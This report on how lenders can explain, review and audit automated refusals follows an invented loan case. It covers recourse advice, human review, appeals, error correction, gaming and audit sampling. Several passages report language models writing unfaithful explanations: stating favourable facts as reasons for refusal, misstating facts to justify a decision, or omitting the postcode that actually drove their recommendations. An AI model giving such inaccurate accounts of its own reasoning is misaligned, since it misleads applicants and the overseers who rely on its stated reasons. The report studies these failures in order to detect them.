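Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, found that safer advice also pushed people towards cases that resembled the majority of successful applicants, which usually meant more effort for minority groups. They found this across 36 datasets used in fairness research and in closer studies of credit data. They suggest that in hiring, such advice could favour formal degrees over self-taught skills.

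They propose that the lender share the burden. Developers often train several models that are about equally accurate, so they could choose the one that keeps the most earlier advice valid. If one piece of advice has probability p of surviving under a randomly chosen model, the chance that it survives under at least one of k such models is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at one half and three models, that is 87.5 per cent. But a lender can use only one model for everybody, and different people's advice may survive under different models. In their experiments, choosing among ten models helped most where about half the advice would have survived anyway, but it didn't always save all the advice.

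A promise with an end date seems simpler. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) trains software to give advice that should hold for a chosen period. The invented lender could give such advice without new software by promising to use its present formula and list if the applicant reapplies within 30 months, which is long enough for the two-year plan. The lender would then make some loans that it would refuse under a newer formula, and it would bear the cost because it chose to change the formula. The promise couldn't cover a loan that the applicant clearly couldn't afford when reapplying.

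### What makes a human review real

If the applicant asks for a review and a loan officer reruns the formula, the score will be 33 again. The officer has to be able to approve a loan at 33 without more paperwork than a refusal needs. They also need enough time to read the file, and information the formula ignored, such as savings or past repayments. They should write their own judgement, such as "savings cover ten months of payments, but the job ends in June", which the applicant can answer, instead of repeating the system's reason that "the score was below 45".

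When the Dutch data protection authority consulted on human review of algorithmic decisions, respondents warned that reviewers overestimate an algorithm's accuracy and focus on the information in front of them. According to PPC Land (2025), they also noticed that some reviewers follow the system for certain groups of people and use their own judgement for others. They asked for screens that let reviewers correct data, a clear procedure for raising doubts, and a record of each disagreement with the system. Some feared that organisations would blame individual reviewers for mistakes caused by the organisation's own choices. Digital Government describes the authority's final guidelines as a set of examples and questions about people, technology, design, process and governance.

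Human review can add nothing even when the reviewer has the authority to change the decision. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they got. Staff could change the result, but the digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation found that they did so in about 0.6 per cent of cases. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months through a largely automated process, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna objected to the report.

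Reviewers with more information can correct decisions more effectively. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who handle reports of child neglect see a risk score for each call. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and in 2020 De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. This is probably because the staff had other information about the family.

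Reviewers may rarely disagree with the system because it is usually right or because they are careless. The lender can test how careful they are by planting errors in old files. If it puts a wrong postcode or income in 50 files and reviewers notice 12 of the errors, the review misses about three quarters of such mistakes. Respondents to the Dutch consultation suggested control questions for a similar purpose.

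### How often appeals succeed

American health insurance provides some of the best data on appeals. Private Medicare insurers refused 3.2 million requests for treatment, wholly or partly, in 2023, according to the research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of the refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 81.7 per cent of the refusals appealed. The figures don't separate automated decisions from human ones. They also don't mean that four in five refusals were wrong, since people probably appeal their strongest cases and some win by supplying a missing document. But about nine in ten refusals stood because nobody challenged them.

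The Dutch survey helps explain why people don't appeal. About a fifth of respondents said that an organisation had made an adverse decision about them that it couldn't explain. Of these, 44 per cent complained to the organisation, 5 per cent went to the data protection authority and 39 per cent complained to nobody. Among those who didn't complain, 31 per cent didn't know they could and 27 per cent didn't know where or how. Of all respondents, 37 per cent didn't know they had a right to human intervention. Only 15 per cent of the people invited answered the survey, and those who didn't may be even less likely to complain.

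A refusal letter can remove some obstacles to appealing by giving a contact, a deadline and the case number, and by including the data in a form the applicant can mark up and send back. The lender should publish how many people appeal as well as how many succeed, because a high success rate can look reassuring even if hardly anyone appeals.

### After a confirmed error

The applicant's old address came from a form that other people used too. The lender searches its evidence records and finds 240 applicants whose addresses were out of date. It reruns their cases with the right ones:

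| Result of the rerun | People | What the lender should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal becomes approval | 20 | Offer the loan and explain the mistake |
| Refusal stands, with a different score | 30 | Send a corrected explanation |
| Approval would have been a refusal | 10 | Leave the loan alone |
| Score stays the same | 180 | Correct the address |

The 30 people who remain refused are easy to overlook. Someone who scored 28 because of a wrong deduction should have had 40, and needs five more points, not 17. Their original letter cited an old postcode, so it no longer gives the real reasons for their refusal, and they may be making plans based on it. The ten people with loans that the formula would have refused did nothing wrong, so the lender should bear the cost of its mistake.

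The lender then has to fix the source of the error, so it changes the form to make applicants confirm their address. If a credit agency had supplied the wrong address, the lender would also tell the agency, so that the next lender doesn't repeat the mistake. It should also check the 2018 to 2023 loans it used to fit the formula for out-of-date addresses, because these could have made the 12-point deduction itself wrong.

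The search can cover thousands of cases. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software that accused people of fraud. The state later reviewed more than 22,000 cases that the software had decided without human involvement and found that about 93 per cent of the accusations were wrong.

If the fault lies in a rented model, only the developer may be able to fix it. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), complains that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often in a worse position to prevent harm. The deployer's contract with the developer should therefore require the developer to investigate confirmed errors.

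### Gaming the system

Some lenders resist giving detailed reasons because they reasonably worry that applicants could use them to cheat. If the invented lender's letter lists the points for each factor, a single letter is enough to work out the whole formula, since 16 points for 40 thousand euros means 0.4 points per thousand. An applicant could then give a sister's address in an unlisted area and gain 12 points without becoming any more likely to repay. Ustun and colleagues accept that lenders may have good reason to use factors that people can't change, partly because these are harder to manipulate.

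Honest changes can also weaken a model. In one made-up example, a person could open savings and retirement accounts with a few dollars in each. If thousands of people did so, having the accounts would no longer indicate careful habits, and people with real savings would lose the benefit when the model was next updated.

However, many of the changes that detailed reasons encourage are ones a lender wants. Someone who reduces their debt ratio from 30 to 18 per cent can repay more easily. The lender can check income against payslips and get the debt figure from a credit agency, so lying about either is difficult. A factor that is easy to fake and hard to check is a poor one even when secret, and the lender could replace it, for example with an average savings balance over a year. Secrecy also protects lenders unevenly, because a broker who submits hundreds of applications can learn the formula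 by trial, while someone applying once cannot.

These replies work less well for fraud checks. A thief who learns that a bank examines transfers above 1,000 euros will send 990, and no document would reveal the trick. The bank can reasonably keep that threshold secret from customers but show it to a regulator. If it blocks a customer's account, it should still say which transactions it questioned and have a person listen to the customer's explanation.

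American refusal notices give reasons but needn't include figures. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* points out that such reasons are less precise than counterfactuals. A notice that lists only "debt ratio" gives little help to someone trying to cheat, but it also leaves an honest applicant guessing whether 25 per cent would be low enough.

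## Writing the explanation and auditing it

The invented lender has an evidence record, tests on changed versions of the case, and a review team, but it still has to use them to write a letter. In this version of the case, the original formula refused the loan and the postcode in the file is correct.

### A smooth letter that fails

Most people would find nothing odd in this invented refusal letter.

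| Line of the letter | Fault |
| --- | --- |
| "Our system carefully assessed your full financial profile." | The formula has four inputs. The lender never asked about savings or past repayments. |
| "Unfortunately, we may not be able to offer you a loan at this time." | The lender has refused the loan, and "may" obscures that. |
| "This is mainly due to your limited time in your job and your level of debt." | With average values for both, the applicant would have scored 42 and still been refused. The line leaves out the postcode. |
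| "Our system is 95 per cent confident in this assessment." | Nothing in the record supports the figure, and the lender has no repayment results for anyone who scored below 45. |
| "We regularly test our models for fairness." | The line names no test and no result. |
| "A longer employment history and lower debts will help you qualify in future." | Three more years in the job and an average debt ratio would bring another refusal. |
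| "For more information, please visit our website." | The applicant gets no case number, no deadline and no person who can change the result. |

The vague wording also has legal risks. According to Hogan Lovells, the Dutch draft cites an Amsterdam court ruling that words such as "may" and "possibly" are unclear, and advises organisations to avoid them.

A language model could write such a letter even if the lender gave it the right figures. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examines explanations that language models wrote from SHAP values. In 86 per cent of the cases where a model got the direction of a factor's effect wrong, it presented a favourable fact as a reason for the adverse decision. In the German credit data, for example, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, although it sounds like a problem. The paper concludes that the models sometimes follow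 their own expectations and sometimes misstate the facts to justify the decision.

### The same refusal in two layers

The Dutch draft recommends a short overview with more detail behind it. The lender's first layer reads:

> We have refused your loan application (case 20417). Our computer system made this decision on 3 March 2026, and no member of staff reviewed it. You scored 33 points and needed 45. You lost 12 points because your postcode is on our list of areas where we have had high losses. With an unlisted postcode, you would have scored 45 and we would have approved the loan. You also earned fewer points than our average applicant for your two years in your job and your debt ratio of 30 per cent. You have until 3 June 2026 to respond. You can check your details on the next page, and if you tell us that one is wrong, we will calculate your score again. You can ask a loan officer to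 reconsider your application and send anything you want them to look at, such as proof of savings. They can approve a loan at any score. You can also object to our use of your postcode. For any of these, call the review team on the number above and quote your case number.

The second layer starts with the evidence and the weights.

| What we used | Your details | Where we got them | Your points | Average applicant's points |
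| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting score | | | 40 | 40 |
| Income before tax | 40,000 euros | Your form | +16 | +18 |
| Debt ratio | 30 per cent | Credit agency, 3 March 2026 | −15 | −12 |
| Time in your job | 2 years | Your form | +4 | +10 |
| Postcode | On our January 2026 list | Your form and our list | −12 | −3 |
| Total | | | 33 | 53 |

It continues:

> The average covers everyone who applied in 2025. A quarter of them lived in listed areas, so the average deduction across all applicants was 3 points. We chose this comparison before you applied. The same details always give 33 points, but that consistency does not show whether you would repay. We have checked our risk figures only on 1,000 borrowers who scored 45 or more, so we cannot give you a reliable risk figure for your score. We did not ask about your savings or past repayments, so they did not count for or against you.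 We hold your date of birth and nationality but do not give them to the system. We set the 12-point deduction using loans we made to other people between 2018 and 2023, so it does not reflect anything you did. We have not sent you the full list of postcodes because we regard it as a trade secret, but the data protection authority can examine it. If you reapply by 3 September 2028, we will use the same formula and list. Even with a listed postcode, you would score 45 with four years in your job, an income of 45,000 euros and a debt ratio of 18 per cent. That is exactly enough, so a higher debt ratio would mean another refusal. If you change employer, your years in the job start again from zero. If you disagree with the loan officer's review, you can complain to the data protection authority.

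A real letter would print the full postcode so that an applicant could spot an old one. The paragraph on reapplying serves the same purpose as Günther and colleagues' explanation cards because it gives the conditions under which the advice holds.

The first layer of the explanation is based on the finding that the lender would have approved the loan without the postcode deduction. This finding holds for any baseline, while the order of the factors depends on which baseline is used.

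American guidance advises against listing more than four reasons, a number that fits easily into a letter. Skadden's *CFPB Applies Adverse Action Notification Requirement* (2024) points out that this guidance has hardly changed in more than 20 years and does not account for AI models. A lender whose model uses hundreds of factors has to choose which to put in the first layer and can list the rest in the second.

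### Versions for a loan officer and an auditor

A loan officer who reviews the case and an auditor who checks the system need the same facts in a different order.

| | Applicant | Loan officer | Auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comes first | The refusal and the postcode | What the system did not know | Copies of the formula and the list |
| Postcode | It made the difference | Confirm the address before relying on the score | How many refusals depend on the deduction, by group |
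| Uncertainty | No reliable risk figure | A score of 33 is not a forecast of default | Results for all 1,000 loans |
| Possible action | Correct, contest, ask for a review or reapply | Approve, refuse or ask for documents | Rerun any case and order changes |

The officer's screen leaves out any argument for the refusal, because explanations of wrong answers have misled reviewers in experiments. The auditor's version is the longest, and only the auditor can see whether the pattern across thousands of letters matches the reasons given in each one.

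### A treatment suggestion with citations

In a hypothetical case, a doctor asks a language model which dose of a drug to give a 78-year-old patient. The model answers, "Start with the lower dose, because the patient has reduced kidney function (hospital guideline, section 4)." Section 4 does recommend the lower dose for patients with a kidney test result below 30. The patient's file contains two results, 28 in a letter from last year and 41 from last week.

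The citation would pass a check of whether the source supports the claim, and the doctor might well accept the suggestion. But the model has applied a sound rule to an old result. A faithful explanation would put this first:

> The system suggests the lower dose, and this depends on a kidney result of 28 from May 2025. The file also contains a newer result of 41, from 2 March 2026. With the original file, the system suggested the lower dose in 18 of 20 runs. When we replaced 28 with 41, it suggested the standard dose in 19 of 20. Section 4 of the guideline recommends the lower dose for results below 30, but removing the section did not change the suggestion, so we cannot show that the system relied on it. The system did not receive the patient's weight or current medicines. Nobody has compared its suggestions with patient outcomes, so we give no confidence figure.

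The doctor can open both results, see that 28 is out of date and choose the standard dose. Unlike the loan applicant, the doctor gets the explanation before deciding, so knowing what most needs checking is more useful than a complete account. The hospital would have to run the tests within the few seconds a doctor will wait, or run them only for suggestions with serious consequences.

Prose can make medical explanations easier to use. In *NEURON* (2026), a study of a system for clinical explanations, narratives written by a language model scored 0.807 on criteria meant to reflect human judgement, compared with 0.558 for SHAP values alone. The narratives covered 94 per cent of the total weight in the SHAP values. Neither figure measures whether a cited document affected the prediction, so the hospital would have to check that separately.

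### Six checks, in order

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes examinations of car-loan companies, some of whose models used more than a thousand variables. The examiners found that the companies had never validated whether their method of choosing the reasons for a refusal gave accurate results, and ordered them to do so. The companies have since sent in reports on their validation work. The bureau doesn't report how many refusal letters gave wrong reasons.

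An auditor of the invented lender could work through six checks, starting with the cheapest.

| Check | What the auditor does | Pass condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence record | Compares every figure, date and factor in the letter with the record and recalculates the score | No mismatches |
| Stated factors | Changes each factor the letter names and reruns the case | Every effect the letter claims appears again |
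| Omitted factors | Changes everything in the record that neither layer mentions | No change alters decisions more often than an irrelevant one does |
| Confidence | Compares each stated risk with the outcomes of recent loans | The stated risk lies in the observed 95 per cent range, which spans no more than ten points. Where there are no outcomes, the letter gives no figure. |
| Readers | Asks 50 people who have read the first layer what decided the case | At least 41 name the postcode |
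| Correction route | Submits test cases with planted errors and follows the letter's advice | The lender corrects every error on time, and every advised change brings approval |

Software can do much of the work of comparing an explanation with the record. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts each factor's rank, direction and value from a written explanation. The system then compares these with the original SHAP figures and reports any mismatch. The extracting model can make mistakes, so a person should check a sample.

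Rerunning a case through a formula gives the same result every time, but a language model's answer can vary between runs. If a letter claims that the model recommended approval in 17 of 20 runs with an unlisted postcode, the auditor's own 20 runs will seldom give exactly 17 approvals. A difference of more than four, though, would happen by chance only about one time in 20.

Established tests of faithfulness can contradict one another, so the auditor should also choose the test before seeing any results. Shanklin and colleagues break this choice into three decisions: which changed cases to compare, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

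The lender's explanation software needs testing as well. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reports trials of tools from seven vendors, and some open-source tools, on four credit card models. Some tools reliably identified the important factors even in complex models, but none was best for every regulatory task. FinRegLab is a non-profit research organisation, and JPMorgan Chase helped fund the project.

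The check for omitted factors catches the most serious fault. The language model that the lender tried on 200 old files would have failed this check, because the postcode changed 35 per cent of its recommendations but was rarely mentioned in the reasons.

Checking the confidence figures requires enough loans. The lender's figure of 20 per cent for borrowers who scored 45 to 54 fails the check because the observed range, 19 to 31 per cent, spans 12 points. The lender has 200 loans and would need about 290 to narrow the range to ten points.

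A model's overall accuracy can't replace this check. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the credit model ranked applicants almost as well as the true risks did. But for refused applicants, its estimate of the log-odds of default was typically off by 0.23 to 0.30. An error of 0.3 would turn a true risk of 25 per cent into an estimate of about 31 per cent.

### What readers understand

Research shows why the lender has to test its letters on readers. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, tested four kinds of explanation on 8,860 adults. Each person read five invented credit decisions, three of them wrong, and chose whether to accept or challenge each one. The table gives the percentage who answered correctly or felt confident.

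| | All the data the lender held | Factors used and their importance | The same, with averages and sources | The same, plus the exact rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Challenged a decision based on wrong data | 92 | 94 | 94 | 92 |
| Challenged a decision that relied too much on one factor | 77 | 71 | 71 | 59 |
| Challenged a decision that ignored a relevant factor | 51 | 40 | 36 | 31 |
| Judged all five decisions correctly, on average | 82 | 79 | 78 | 75 |
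| Identified the most important factor | 67 | 85 | 83 | 85 |
| Felt confident about challenging a decision | 72 | 78 | 76 | 76 |

People who saw the importance of each factor were much better at naming the one that mattered most, but worse at noticing that the decision was unreasonable. The exact rule made this worse still. Belton and colleagues suggest that extra information may hide errors, or that a rule may lead people to check whether the lender followed it rather than whether the rule makes sense. The complete list of data may also have helped by showing what the algorithm ignored, such as an income of £280,000. The lender's second layer therefore includes the information it held or could have asked for but didn't use.

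The participants judged hypothetical applicants, and two of the three errors were matters of judgement, so real applicants may behave differently. But a lender can't replace the test with a satisfaction survey, because the participants who felt more confident did worse overall.

The pass mark of 41 readers out of 50 allows for luck. If only 70 per cent of all readers could say what decided the case, a letter would pass about one time in 25. If 85 per cent could, as with the clearest letters in the study, it would pass about four times in five.

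### Following the letter's advice

The auditor tests the correction process by acting as an applicant. In ten test cases, the auditor plants a wrong address or income, asks for a correction, and records how long the lender takes and who makes the change. The auditor also makes each change the letter recommends and reruns the case.

This last step finds faults that reading the letter would miss. Arunkumar had three models tell people what to change after a refusal with several possible reasons. More than 80 per cent of the explanations proposed a usable change, but making exactly that change led to approval in only 17 to 21 per cent of cases. Checking only whether the reasons are correct misses such faults, because language models acting as judges rated 84 to 89 per cent of explanations four or five out of five for correctness.

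Asking the judges whether the advice would work is a better check, but its reliability depends on the judge. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, while Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. Advice for the invented lender can be checked without a judge by putting the new values into the lender's formula.

### How many letters to check

Suppose the auditor draws 100 letters at random and finds no faults. If a share p of all the lender's letters is faulty, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The chance falls to 5 per cent when:

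p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

A true fault rate of about 3 per cent is therefore still compatible with a clean sample of 100 letters. If the lender refuses 40,000 people a year, that could mean 1,200 wrong letters. When no faults are found, the upper limit on the fault rate is roughly three divided by the number of letters checked, so a limit of 1 per cent takes about 300 clean letters and 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. One fault in 100 letters raises the limit to about 4.7 per cent.

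These limits apply to the lender's letters as a whole. If one refused applicant in ten is over 65, a sample of 100 will contain about ten letters to people of that age, and finding no faults in those ten is compatible with a fault rate of up to 26 per cent for the group. The auditor should draw a separate sample for any group that might get worse explanations.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every fault. The lender can test this by adding 20 letters with known faults to the pile. If the auditor finds 16, the limit for 100 clean letters rises from about 3 per cent to 3.7 per cent. After fixing a fault, the auditor needs a new random sample, because rechecking the old letters would only show that the lender has repaired the cases it knew about.

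### What it costs

For the invented lender, checking 300 letters at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours. Ten test corrections at two hours each take another 20 hours, and paying 50 readers five euros each costs 250 euros. Human reviews take more time. If one refused applicant in 20 asks for a review, and each review takes 15 minutes, the lender needs 500 hours a year.

Rerunning the formula costs almost nothing. With a language model, the lender would have to run the original file, a version with an irrelevant change and four versions with one factor changed in each. Running each of these 20 times takes 120 runs per letter. Testing all 40,000 refusals would take 4.8 million runs, or 48,000 euros at an assumed price of one cent per run. Testing only the 300 sampled letters would cost 360 euros, but then the other letters couldn't include tested statements about the applicant's own case. A lender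 comparing a language model with a formula should include this expense in the model's price.

### When the checks fail

If the letters don't match the record, the lender can stop generating prose and use fixed statements. Staff write a sentence such as "Your postcode is on our list of high-loss areas, and this took 12 points off your score" and test it on readers once, and a program fills in the factor and the points from the record. The result is stiffer than generated prose, but the program can't present a favourable fact as a reason for refusal. Arunkumar likewise concludes that explanations of eligibility decisions should come from the decision rules.

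Fixed statements don't help when the lender doesn't know what moved the decision. If the postcode affected a language model's decision but the model's reasons omit it, a program that copies those reasons into sentences will omit it too. The lender then needs a simpler model, such as its old formula, to make the decision, with the language model used only to read figures from payslips. The letter should leave out any figure that fails the confidence check until the lender has enough outcomes to support it.

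If no simpler model is accurate enough, loan officers can decide the cases from the file instead of the system's recommendation. At 15 minutes each, 40,000 cases a year would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time staff.

A lender that can't afford the staff and can't find out why its system refuses people shouldn't deploy the system. Before the audit, it should set the conditions for stopping, since it will be tempted to relax them once it has paid for the software.
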